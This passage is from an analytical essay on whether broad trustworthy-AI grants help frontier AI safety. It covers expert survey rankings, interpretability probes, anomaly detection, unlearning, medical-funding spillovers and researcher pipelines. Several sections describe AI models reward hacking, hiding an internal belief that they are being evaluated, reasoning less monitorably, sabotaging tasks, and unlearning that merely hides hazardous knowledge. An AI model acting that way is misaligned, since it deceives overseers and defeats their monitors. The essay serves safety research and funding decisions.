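Shlegeris also noticed a tension in Leech's evidence. Leech had listed nine relevant contributions by academics over two decades, including inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a person's goals from their behaviour), but then said that two pieces of explicit safety work from 2019 alone seemed more significant. Leech replied that the nine were just ones he had come across. Another commenter doubted that the size of the adjacent field shows much about how neglected safety is, since nobody would say animal welfare gets enough attention because so many academics study animals.

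Neither discount was measured, and each academic counts for five times as much under the 80% discount as under the 96% one. The two groups have also become harder to tell apart since 2020, as Leech expected, and outsiders now write most of the frontier-safety papers at the main conferences.

### What specialists think

A survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy allows a rough comparison between lines of research. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, listed 105 technical areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 people did so. They rated their agreement with two statements from 1 to 5:

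- *Importance*: solving the area's core challenges and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion of economic damage.
- *Tractability*: an extra $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a score for promise, with a maximum of 25. Someone who was neutral on both statements would give an area a 9, and someone who agreed with both would give it a 16.

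| Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.50 |
| Uncertainty quantification | 3.75 (4) | 3.75 (4) | 14.06 |
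| Explainability | 4.00 (7) | 3.43 (7) | 13.71 |
| Defending against jailbreaks and prompt injections | 3.75 (4) | 3.25 (4) | 12.19 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 (11) | 3.09 (11) | 11.80 |
| Adversarial robustness to perturbations | 3.25 (4) | 3.00 (4) | 9.75 |
| Control theory applications in AI safety | 3.09 (11) | 2.60 (10) | 8.04 |

Uncertainty quantification means working out how sure a model should be of its answers. Perturbations are small, deliberate changes to an input, such as altered pixels in a photograph. Both are standard subjects in trustworthy AI, and both scored well below the evaluation of deception. Perturbations scored 9.75, which is close to neutral, so the raters were lukewarm about the subject but did not reject it. That is about half the score for deception, but agreement on a five-point scale doesn't measure how well research transfers to the most advanced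 systems or how much a grant reduces risk.

Most of these averages come from only a few raters. If one of the four raters of uncertainty quantification had scored it one point higher on both statements, its score would have been 16, moving it from 35th place to a tie for 19th. It would have needed three extra points on each statement to tie with deception, so that gap is less fragile. Different people also rated different areas, and O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether raters favoured their own areas.

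The low scores for formal verification and control theory come from more raters, and they matter for the NSF programme because it drew heavily on both fields. The raters had chosen to rate these subjects as part of a field they knew, which would normally raise the scores. However, the area with the most disagreement in the whole survey was "building verifiable and robust AI architectures", with 12 raters and a score of 13.06. Some specialists evidently think the kind of guarantees NSF asked for could matter a great deal.

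The survey is less helpful on the rest of trustworthy AI. O'Brien and colleagues dropped any area with two or fewer ratings on either statement. This removed 29 of the 105 areas, including everything under fairness, privacy, accountability and ethics, as well as robotics and the rest of the category for systems other than language models. The survey therefore couldn't rank the NSF programme's largest subject. The missing ratings don't show that researchers would have rated these areas low. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited researchers whose work they had cited while drawing up a list centred on language models, and they acknowledge that the sample may underrepresent specialists in privacy and fairness.

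The threshold for severe harm probably affected the ranking too. It is close to the one in California's law and far below human extinction. A fault shared by a whole fleet of self-driving cars, or a badly controlled power grid, could kill 100 people. A threshold this low should raise the ranking of ordinary reliability research, but it still ranked below deception and monitoring. Raters considering only extinction might have ranked it even lower.

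Multiplying importance by tractability also builds in some of the preference that Wentworth complains about. Raters considered eliciting latent knowledge, Alice's problem, more important than debate (4.25 against 4.10) but less tractable (3.25 against 3.50). Debate, Bob's problem, therefore scores slightly higher on promise (14.35 against 13.81). A funder with $10 million and two years may be right to prefer debate, but one with more time and money could reasonably consider importance alone.

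Targeted funders don't always agree with these specialists either. Research on optimisation came last of the 76 ranked areas, with a score of 4.67 from three raters, but the UK AI Security Institute still chose the Stanford project on optimisers for its Alignment Project.

### From explaining models to monitoring them

Interpretability is the most encouraging case among research areas that have had time to transfer to advanced systems. In 2020, Leech described transparency as a huge academic fad and noted that 6 of 11 proposals for aligning advanced AI relied on it. Hospitals and banks want explanations of individual decisions, while frontier-risk funders want to know whether a model is hiding something.

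One simple tool, the probe, came out of academic work in the 2010s on what information each layer of a neural network holds. While a model runs, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Researchers collect activations from examples they have already labelled, and fit a small classifier to them:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the activations, $w$ and $b$ are what the classifier learns, and $p$ is its estimate of the probability that the labelled feature, such as a part of speech, is present. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, applies the same tool to AI agents. Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The researchers found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and built probes that detect the hacking while the agent is working.

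Newer tools can explain a model's activations without labelled examples. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of a language model. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain real information about the model's internal state. Nothing in the training requires the description to be readable or true, but the researchers found that descriptions became more informative during training. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's internal state reflected a belief that it was being evaluated, but its output didn't mention this.

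Lindsey's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of the mechanisms inside neural networks. In December 2026 he announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that it now concentrates more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor from outside. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic already runs monitors based on models' internal activity, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

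A black-box monitor like the one Apollo Research is building may therefore become less useful as models improve. It is about as clear an example of targeted work as one could find, so targeted work can also fail to carry over to more advanced systems. The UK government's AI Security Institute is cautious about all kinds of monitoring. Its *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many of the techniques are new, their limits are poorly understood, and some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops.

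How much credit mainstream research deserves for all this is debatable. Academics supplied probes and many of the basic tools, but it took people worried about deception to apply them to deceptive models. A year before Lindsey's announcement, Nanda and colleagues had moved their team at Google DeepMind away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems on which they could measure progress. Wentworth could fairly call both moves a retreat to the streetlight. Henry quotes Nanda's view that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, but that "failure to do so tells us little".

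### Detecting the unfamiliar

Out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs unlike a model's training data, has moved less far. The University of Wisconsin's NSF project belongs to this line of research. One common method records a model's activations on ordinary data and works out their average $\mu$ and their covariance $\Sigma$, a table of how they vary together. It then measures how far the activations $h$ for a new input lie from that average, allowing for the normal variation:

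$$d = \sqrt{(h - \mu)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)}$$

If $d$ exceeds a set threshold, the system passes the case to a person. This is a sensible precaution for an X-ray from an unfamiliar scanner.

An AI agent that is sabotaging its work poses a different problem, because its task may look ordinary, while honest agents often meet unfamiliar tasks. Suppose a company runs 10 million agent sessions a day, ten of which involve sabotage, and its detector flags 1% of the honest ones. Staff would have to review about 100,000 false alarms a day to catch at most ten real cases. Cutting the false alarms to 100 a day would require a detector that flags only one honest session in 100,000.

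Christiano's Alignment Research Center has proposed a version called mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for outputs that a model produced for unusual reasons, whether or not the inputs were unusual. This is much closer to what a frontier-risk funder needs. It still involves learning what is normal and flagging departures from it, but defining an unusual reason is a hard research problem that did not arise in the X-ray work. Critch and Krueger conceded that research on self-driving cars might generalise, but Critch has also written that contributions to robustness on unfamiliar inputs are not particularly helpful to existential safety.

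### Forgetting that turned out to be hiding

Machine unlearning has transferred poorly to safety work so far. It began largely as privacy research, in response to people's right to have their data deleted. Retraining a model without one person's records is reliable but takes a lot of computation, so researchers looked for ways to adjust the finished model until it behaved as if it had never been trained on them. Safety researchers later borrowed the idea to remove knowledge that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon.

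Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined publicly released models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity material. They compared each neuron in the altered models with the same neuron in the original to see how each method had lowered the model's accuracy and whether the model still contained the facts. Most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Where the forgetting carried over to new questions, the mechanism resembled a backdoor, a learned switch that certain inputs trigger.

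Security makes different demands on a method than privacy does, because someone who wants to misuse a model will look for what it has suppressed, and anyone who can download the model has unlimited time to look. Hiding knowledge may still help in a product that runs only on the developer's own computers, where the developer can add other safeguards. The greater danger is that a developer takes a low score on a test of hazardous knowledge as proof that the knowledge is gone, which is the false security Critch and Krueger warned about. The closest area in the IAPS survey, limiting models' ability to perform harmful tasks, scored 10.08 and was among the areas where raters disagreed most.

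However, Shone and Dunlap's results only partly favour interpretability over conventional methods. When they used individual neurons to detect harmful text, the neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than ordinary classifiers trained on labelled examples. A funder who had paid for better text classifiers, without considering catastrophic risk, would usually have ended up with the more accurate detector.

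### What medical research suggests

Three case histories can't establish how often research helps with a problem its funder didn't choose, but medicine has much better data. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2018) examines how funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's biggest public funder of biomedical research, affected the patents that drug and biotechnology companies obtained between 1980 and 2012.

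The NIH may put money into a field just when its prospects improve, and companies would then have patented more anyway, so a simple correlation between funding and patents could mislead. To isolate the effect of funding, Azoulay and colleagues used a quirk of the NIH's rules. Expert panels score the applications, and each institute funds its best-ranked ones in order until its money runs out. Applications just above and just below the cutoff are very similar, so which of them win is partly luck. Some research areas have more winners near the cutoff than expected, and so receive a windfall. Azoulay and colleagues compared later patenting across areas with larger and smaller windfalls. They linked grants to the resulting papers, and those papers to the patents that cited them, whatever disease the patent concerned.

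An extra $10 million of NIH money led to about 2.7 additional company patents, or roughly one for every two or three grants. Half of these patents were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for. The estimate accounts for any private research that public money displaced. *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting*, an NBER digest of the study, adds that companies did not cut back in other research areas.

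Defenders of broad funding can fairly cite this as evidence that a narrow view of a grant's purpose misses much of its value. But the spillovers may not reach the particular disease a funder cares about. The NIH has 27 institutes and centres. Suppose, as a great simplification, that each covers one disease and that its spillovers spread evenly over the other 26. Of the 2.7 patents, 1.35 would be for the intended disease and about 0.05 for each of the others. A charity concerned with one disease would then get about 4% as many relevant patents from a grant for a different disease as from a grant for its own, a transfer of 0.04. If a closely related disease received a third of all the spillovers, the transfer between those two would be 0.33. By this analogy, how much a robotics grant helps with controlling frontier models depends on how closely related the two are, and the total amount of spillover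 is a poor guide to that.

An earlier study by Danielle Li, Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat looked at whether targeting makes research more useful. According to MIT's *NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017), they found no significant difference between basic and applied grants in how often the grants helped generate patents, and about 35% of grants aimed at a disease led to patents, against 30% of the rest. Here too the researchers counted patents for any purpose. The small gap suggests that untargeted science is nearly as likely as targeted science to be useful to somebody, which supports broad public funding of science more than a fund with a single goal.

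Medical research also has a commercial incentive that safety research often lacks. A drug company that finds a useful result in an unrelated field can patent a treatment and sell it, while an AI developer often has less to gain from adapting a safeguard that its customers can't see. Azoulay and colleagues stress that the benefits of public research arrive after long and variable delays. A funder who expects dangerous systems within three years can't wait that long for a robotics result to reach frontier AI.

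## Does broad funding supply researchers for frontier-risk work?

A grant for safe robots may never produce a result that helps with frontier AI, yet still pay for the training of someone who later works on it. Open Philanthropy made a version of this argument in 2021, when it gave Stanford $1.5 million over three years for alignment research led by Percy Liang. It hoped the money would "build a pipeline for younger researchers", according to the grant description copied in Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)*. Liang's grant was for alignment, so his students were already closer to frontier-risk work than students on a robustness or robotics grant are.

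### How a grant could add people

Most research grants pay for doctoral students, and some of those students may go into frontier safety. To show that a grant had this effect, a funder would need a list of the students it paid for, their jobs several years later, and the jobs of similar students in laboratories that narrowly missed out on funding. Without that comparison, the funder can't tell how many of its students would have gone into the field anyway.

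A grant may also draw established academics towards frontier problems. If it did, their publications would shift towards those problems more than their field's did. Papers that credit the grant are limited evidence, because researchers are expected to produce some work on the topic they were funded to study. Continued work on frontier risk after the money ran out would be stronger evidence.

Funding from a national science agency can also make safety research more respectable, so that young academics can take it up with less fear for their careers. The director of NSF said the agency's commitment to the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme "sends a clear message to the AI research community". This effect is the hardest to measure because it would mostly reach people who never applied for a grant. One could check whether attitudes and hiring changed sooner in the disciplines the programme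 covered than in others, but ChatGPT, which changed attitudes everywhere, appeared about a year before the programme's first awards.

### The robustness grants of 2021

In 2021 Open Philanthropy made at least 12 grants to academics for research on robustness, mostly adversarial robustness, "as a means to improve AI safety". It filed them under potential risks from advanced AI. These grants are a reasonable test case because robustness is a standard part of trustworthy AI and five years have passed.

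| Researcher | University | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Madry | MIT | $1,430,000 |
| Ludwig Schmidt | Washington | $730,000 |
| Wieland Brendel | Tübingen | $590,000 |
| Shibani Santurkar | Stanford | $330,792 |
| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | $330,792 |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 |
| Dawn Song | UC Berkeley | $330,000 |
| David Wagner | UC Berkeley | $330,000 |
| Robin Jia | Southern California | $320,000 |
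| Matthias Hein | Tübingen | $300,000 |
| Cihang Xie | UC Santa Cruz | $265,000 |
| Aditi Raghunathan | UC Berkeley | $87,829 |
| Total | | about $5.4 million |

Two of the 12 went on to prominent frontier-safety roles, both at OpenAI. Kolter joined the company's board in August 2024, and OpenAI (2024) cited his work on safety, alignment and the robustness of classifiers as a reason for choosing him. He chairs its Safety and Security Committee, which Fortune (2025) described as a four-person panel that can halt the release of a model it finds unsafe. Kolter says the committee's work covers far more than existential concerns, including badly designed chatbots that harm people's mental health. He still chaired the committee in September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano was joining it.

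Madry, who received the largest of the 12 grants, led OpenAI's preparedness team, which tracked and helped protect against catastrophic risks from frontier models. In July 2024 the company moved him to a job on AI reasoning, according to NBC Connecticut's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. That job was closer to capabilities research. He has since left OpenAI to work on the economic effects of AI, according to AIChief's *Aleksander Madry Exits OpenAI*, which credits the news to The Verge. Skills that are useful for safety are also useful to a company building stronger models.

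The other ten apparently took no comparable role, though a research job inside a company is easier to miss than a seat on its board. Some stayed in robustness research. Open Philanthropy gave Raghunathan another $343,235 after she became a professor at Carnegie Mellon, again for work on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. These grants may well have helped her build a career in robustness, but that alone doesn't supply a researcher for frontier-risk work.

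Kolter and Madry may have moved anyway. Both were established professors before 2021, and OpenAI wanted people with their expertise regardless of who had funded it. A grant may also do little to change a researcher's direction. Brendel co-wrote *On evaluating adversarial robustness*, a guide to testing defences, two years before Open Philanthropy funded him to work on robustness. People also make the same move without a publicly known frontier-risk grant. Alex Beutel, who leads safety research at OpenAI, previously co-led a responsible machine-learning team at Google, according to Beutel's website.

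Companies can also offer far more money. In December 2025 OpenAI was offering a new head of preparedness a salary of about $550,000, according to Fortune (2025). Nine of the 12 academics received less than that for three years of research. A fair test of the grants would compare the 12 with robustness researchers of similar standing whom Open Philanthropy didn't fund, but two movers out of 12 would still be too few to settle the question.

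These academics' students might be a better measure of success than the academics themselves. Hein supervises a doctoral student who does freelance red-teaming for OpenAI, but it is unclear whether the grant paid for any of that student's training. Public grant pages rarely name students, but a funder could learn a lot with little effort by asking each of its 12 grantees for a list of them.

Open Philanthropy also spent very small sums on bringing people together. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists a $3,000 grant from April 2021 for a workshop on security and safety at the ICLR conference. The speakers included Kolter, Madry, Wagner and Raghunathan, along with Catherine Olsson, who investigated most of the robustness grants for Open Philanthropy. If the aim was to get robustness researchers talking to people worried about frontier risk, the workshop did so for less than 0.1% of the cost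 of the robustness grants.

### What became of the NSF investigators?

It is too early to judge the students on the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, because the first awards are about three years old and many of the doctoral students they support are probably still studying.

The investigators' own interests have broadened, at least on paper. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), which came out of their February 2025 meeting, proposes research on several subjects far from self-driving cars:

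- attacks on AI agents that use outside tools, including attackers planting hidden triggers in the training data;
- groups of agents, where one agent might talk another into an error or a rogue agent might exploit the rest;
- models that reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek-R1;
- the use of interpretability to find which internal circuits produce harmful behaviour.

Five of the agenda's 16 references have at least one author who works in frontier safety, such as Stephen Casper, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, or Adam Gleave of FAR.AI. That is more contact with the field than the original list of projects suggests. But the outside specialists at the meeting may have supplied most of these ideas, and an agenda only lists work that people think someone should do. The investigators' own later papers would be better evidence, and the evidence from the Harvard and Delaware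 teams' work so far is mixed.

Academics from the programme's home disciplines can also reach frontier questions by another route. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework for AI systems with formal safety guarantees. Its 17 authors include Clark Barrett and Sanjit Seshia, who work on formal methods, alongside Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others known for their concern about frontier risk. Four of them thank the British government for hosting the Bletchley summit, where they discovered how similar their agendas were, and call this a key cause of the paper. Barrett had also shared a $153,820 grant from Open Philanthropy in 2022, specifically for alignment research. The summit and the small targeted grant both came before the move to frontier questions, but this does not prove that either caused it.

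Paying established scientists to change topic is usually expensive. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Kyle Myers (2020) used NIH data to estimate how scientists respond to calls for research on particular subjects. Getting one scientist to change direction by even a small amount, one standard deviation on his measure, took at least $1 million in expectation. The price is probably lower in machine learning, where a researcher can often start on a new subject with the same computers and students. Still, a typical robustness grant was about $330,000 over three years, and it paid people to keep studying a subject they already knew.

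Myers also found that targeted grants may be worth their extra cost because they attract more productive scientists. A funder who wants established academics to work on frontier risk should therefore probably ask for that work directly and expect to pay extra for them to change topics.

### Who works with whom

Researchers often enter a new subject through a co-author, so collaboration patterns are also relevant. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They selected the papers with keywords and a language model, and labelled each one as safety, ethics or mixed. They then built a co-authorship network of the 4,564 researchers who had written at least two of these papers.

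They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. If there are only two groups, the overall figure is higher than both because each link between the fields counts once in the total but lowers both fields' own figures. For every 100 links within safety, there would be 77 within ethics and 36 between the fields, so 177 of the 213 links, or 83%, would stay inside one field. If people chose co-authors without regard to field, only about half would, so the separation is large. However, 51% of the authors in the network had a mixed record, and the arithmetic suggests that the 83.1% either leaves them out or assigns them to one side.

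Roytburg and Miller also conclude that very few people connect safety and ethics research. Their abstract, including in the 2026 version, attributes more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of papers, but the underlying result is about authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains from safety to ethics. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. This concentration therefore comes almost entirely from a few people having a great many co-authors, rather than from the divide between the fields.

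Safety and ethics are also not especially remote from each other. Co-authorship chains of five steps or fewer connect 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 23.6% of pairs within safety and 15.0% within ethics.

Roytburg and Miller's choice of keywords matters most for broad grants. Their terms for safety include robustness, out-of-distribution data and formal verification, as well as deception and existential risk, so most of the NSF investigators would count as safety researchers even if they had never written about frontier models. The study therefore doesn't show whether people who work on robust robots collaborate with people who work on scheming. It is more informative about grants for fairness, privacy and accountability, whose recipients will seldom have a co-author in safety who could draw them into that field. Roytburg and Miller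 would like conferences to require joint work between technical and social scientists, and a funder could attach the same condition to a grant.

### Was it a mistake to court the mainstream?

More researchers help only if they work on the right problems. *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, an essay by a former OpenAI researcher, argues that the alignment field lost more than it gained by trying to win over mainstream machine learning. An ontology here means the basic concepts that researchers in a field use. In the mainstream ontology, a system's goals came from the reward function its designers wrote, so even the idea of giving an AI an instruction in plain language was hard to express. Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in, was also hard to express.

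According to the essay, alignment researchers spent years translating such ideas and sometimes confused themselves in the process. One example is the term "goal misgeneralisation", which implies that there was a single correct way for the model to generalise. Mainstream researchers who accepted an idea often failed to follow it through, partly because doing so would have upset their career plans. Large language models eventually made several of the ideas hard to avoid, and the mainstream adopted them without much persuasion. The essay calls Open Philanthropy's push for engagement "a significant mistake", and its author admits having joined in.

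One of the essay's examples is partly evidence against its argument. The author believes that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, moved into alignment research largely because he began to take situational awareness seriously after Ajeya Cotra gave a talk there. Engagement through one talk therefore seems to have recruited one of the most senior people in the field. The author replies that Sutskever's next project stayed within mainstream concepts and was unpromising from the start. A commenter recalls that the project was meant to frame alignment so that mainstream researchers could contribute, and agrees that it didn't work out. The author also grants that putting "out-of-context reasoning" in mainstream terms seems to have helped Owain Evans and others do interesting experiments, and that mainstream researchers are good at making alignment researchers more precise.

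This account is one insider's recollection, and the essay gives no count of the useful people the engagement brought in. The essay also criticises today's alignment field, including many recipients of targeted grants, for relying on vague concepts such as scheming. It therefore gives a funder a reason to doubt broad grants as a recruiting tool, but little reason to trust targeted grants instead.

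Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes the opposite danger. (Coefficient Giving is the publication's main funder.) Many frontier-safety researchers live, work and socialise in a few places, take money from the same donors, and publish on their own forums. This lets them work quickly, since someone who knows an applicant has less to check. But specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods because they ignore mainstream conferences. Some critics compare research on scheming to ape-language studies 50 years ago, in which enthusiasts read too much into what the animals did. A small group that agrees about AI's dangers may also read too much into a model's behaviour.

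This is a good argument for outside scrutiny but a weaker one for broad grants. A professor who works on robust image classifiers and never reads a paper on scheming won't catch mistakes in that research. A funder could get the scrutiny more directly through targeted grants that pay mainstream academics to replicate frontier-safety results.

AI safety is also much more respectable in academia than it was in 2021. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" and says academia has no shortage of students. She and a co-author have described how students looking for advisers and funders looking for people to fund drew language researchers into interpretability. If they are right, established academics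 were following student demand and targeted money. A broad grant that made safety respectable could have been valuable in 2021 but would add little today.

### Fellowships and the time left

The alternative to training people through broad grants is to pay for those who already want to do frontier-risk work. Suppose a programme costs $c$ per person, and a trainee goes into frontier safety with probability $p_1$, or $p_0$ without the programme. Then

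$$\text{cost per additional researcher} = \frac{c}{p_1 - p_0}$$

Some of the costs are public. Open Philanthropy gave Xie a follow-on grant of $114,000 for two graduate students, or $57,000 each, which probably covers only part of a doctorate. It also ran a fellowship for doctoral students in machine learning. The 2021 class of four fellows cost $1 million according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class*, or $1.3 million according to Good Ventures' database, which works out to $250,000 to $325,000 per fellow.

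The probabilities are the hardest part to estimate. In an invented example, suppose a robustness grant raises a student's chance of entering frontier safety from 2% to 5%, and a fellowship raises a fellow's from 40% to 60%. An additional researcher then costs $1.9 million through the grant and $1.25 million through the fellowship, even though each fellowship place costs over four times as much as a grant. If the grant raised the chance by 4.6 points instead of three, an additional researcher would cost about the same either way. This comparison leaves out the research that the students and fellows produce.

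A high placement rate alone doesn't show that a fellowship works, because it may have picked people who were going into the field anyway. Gleave, for example, was in Open Philanthropy's 2022 class and went on to found FAR.AI. Open Philanthropy's announcement describes him as a fifth-year doctoral student who already worked on robustness and on learning human values, so he would probably have stayed in the field without the fellowship.

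MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors in alignment, is more clearly aimed at frontier work. One early grant listed by Open Philanthropy was for $195,000, smaller than 11 of the 12 robustness grants. In 2022 Open Philanthropy gave MATS and its partner organisations about $5 million for the programme, close to the total for the 12 robustness grants. Transformer reports that applications then rose roughly twentyfold in three years, and that MATS is now almost as hard to get into as Harvard. With so many applicants near the cutoff, MATS could estimate $p_1 - p_0$ fairly well by comparing the later careers of those it narrowly accepted and those it narrowly rejected.

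The surge in applications also weakens the case for using broad grants to find more beginners, since the field already turns most applicants away. It has a greater need for supervisors. On that view, a grant that persuades one established professor to take on frontier-safety students could be worth more than several doctoral places on a robotics project.

The difference is bigger if dangerous systems arrive soon. Sam Toyer began a doctorate under Stuart Russell at Berkeley in 2018, finished in 2024, and now works on OpenAI's model safety team, according to CHAI's *Sam Toyer*. If a doctorate takes six years and dangerous systems arrive in $T$ years, a student who starts now has $T - 6$ years to work before then, or none if $T$ is below six. Someone who retrains in six months has $T - 0.5$ years.

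| Years until dangerous systems | Useful years after a doctorate | Useful years after six months' retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 2 | 7.5 |
| 15 | 9 | 14.5 |

A funder who thinks these three dates are equally likely would expect about 3.7 useful years from the doctoral student and 8.2 from the other recruit. More than 80% of the doctoral student's expected years come from the case where dangerous systems are 15 years away, so training researchers through broad grants helps mainly if timelines are long.

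This is a little unfair to doctoral students, who do research while they study. Before he graduated, Gleave showed that one agent can learn to behave in ways that make another fail, which is called an adversarial policy. But a student on a robustness or robotics grant spends those years on the grant's subject, so most of the benefit to frontier safety comes after the doctorate. Established academics can move much faster. Kolter was on OpenAI's board three years after his grant, when a student who began a doctorate on the same grant would have been about halfway through.

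## When does uncertainty justify a mixed portfolio?

Investors diversify for a reason that most philanthropists don't share, yet defenders of broad grants often borrow the investors' argument. They say a prudent funder should spread its money because nobody knows whether reliability research will carry over to much stronger systems.

Suppose someone can bet their entire savings of $1 million on a coin toss that pays $2.2 million or nothing. The bet is worth $1.1 million on average, but most people should refuse it because losing everything would hurt them far more than a second million would help. Suppose instead that a charity can either save 100 lives for certain or toss a coin to save 220 or none. The 220th person has as much to lose as the first, so a funder that only wants to maximize expected good should toss the coin. In *Worldview Diversification*, its current account of how it divides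 money among causes, Coefficient Giving accepts that philanthropy has no equivalent of going bankrupt.

### The case for one best bet

The economist Steven Landsburg took this reasoning to its conclusion. Landsburg (1997), in *Giving your all*, argued that a donor who cares only about the recipients should pick one charity and give it everything. Let $U(x, y)$ be the expected good when two charities have $x$ and $y$ dollars. Small gifts of $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ change it by about

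$$\Delta U \approx \frac{\partial U}{\partial x}\,\Delta x + \frac{\partial U}{\partial y}\,\Delta y$$

Each derivative is the good that one more dollar does at that charity. If the first charity's derivative is larger, every dollar given to the second does less good than it would have done at the first. Uncertainty about the charities doesn't change this, because $U$ is already an average over everything that might happen.

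Landsburg also imagined a donor who plans to give to the anti-poverty charity CARE today and the American Cancer Society tomorrow, and then hears that somebody else is giving to CARE. Few donors would drop CARE for that reason, so their own gift to CARE is no reason to switch to the cancer charity the next day either. He suspected that people who split their gifts mostly enjoy having helped several causes.

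This seems right for a small donor to frontier-risk work. Someone with $20,000 who expects more from targeted grants than from broad ones should put all of it into targeted grants, however unsure they are. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defended splitting, but only for large funders. He wrote in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) that splitting made no sense for an individual giving $100 or even $100,000 a year.

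The approximation fails when a gift is large enough to change what the next dollar can achieve. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025. At that scale, Landsburg's thought experiment leads to the opposite conclusion. If another funder has just paid for the best projects on a subject, a large funder should consider moving on to the next subject.

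### Reasons to spread the money

Diminishing returns are the simplest reason to split the money. Karnofsky guessed in 2016 that tens of millions of dollars a year could pay for the best opportunities in a cause such as AI risk, and that beyond this point ten times the money would do only about twice as much good. He imagined a funder choosing among ten worldviews, his term for sets of debatable beliefs that each favour a certain kind of giving, where one worldview is five times as good as each of the others. If a fixed sum does 1 unit of good under an ordinary worldview, it does 5 under the best one. Putting ten such sums into the best worldview does 10 units of good, while putting one into each worldview does 5 + 9 = 14.

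The result in that example depends on having ten worldviews. With only two and the same curve, an even split produces 9.7 units, slightly less than the 10 from funding the better one alone. The best split puts about 9% into the weaker one and produces 10.7 units. A frontier-risk funder choosing between targeted and broad grants is closer to this two-worldview case.

Coefficient Giving now spends far more on AI than the tens of millions Karnofsky had in mind, but the field has also grown, so his guess is a poor guide to where returns level off today. Targeted work also covers several subjects, so a funder who runs short of good interpretability projects can fund multi-agent safety before turning to research on self-driving cars.

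A mixed portfolio also helps a funder learn. Karnofsky pointed out that a funder active in several areas has staff and knowledge ready if its views change. It can also judge itself better, since ten long shots with no success would suggest that something was wrong. But a funder learns about the continuity assumption from a broad grant only if somebody checks whether the results carry over to stronger models.

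Testing the continuity assumption first could be worth a lot. Suppose a funder has $100 million and thinks there is a 30% chance that the assumption is true. Returns are constant, broad grants work only if the assumption is true, and targeted grants work only if it is false. Without more evidence, the funder would put everything into targeted grants, with a 70% chance of success. A study that settled the question would be worth up to $30 million. One that gave the right answer 80% of the time would be worth up to $12.5 million. One that was right only 70% of the time would be worth nothing, because even if it supported the assumption, broad grants would be no more likely to work than targeted ones. The study might apply one robustness method to a series of increasingly capable models. That would itself be a targeted grant, and 20 unrelated robotics projects would not provide the same evidence.

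Philosophers disagree about whether risk aversion justifies splitting donations. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, argues that people may be cautious about their own welfare but should maximise expected welfare when they choose for others. He allows that donors may have other reasons to split, but thinks the most persuasive ones apply to large grant-making institutions. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, holds that aversion to risk, or to ambiguity (uncertainty about the probabilities themselves), can be a good reason to divide money between charities. The continuity assumption is ambiguous in this sense, since no one has a well-grounded probability for it.

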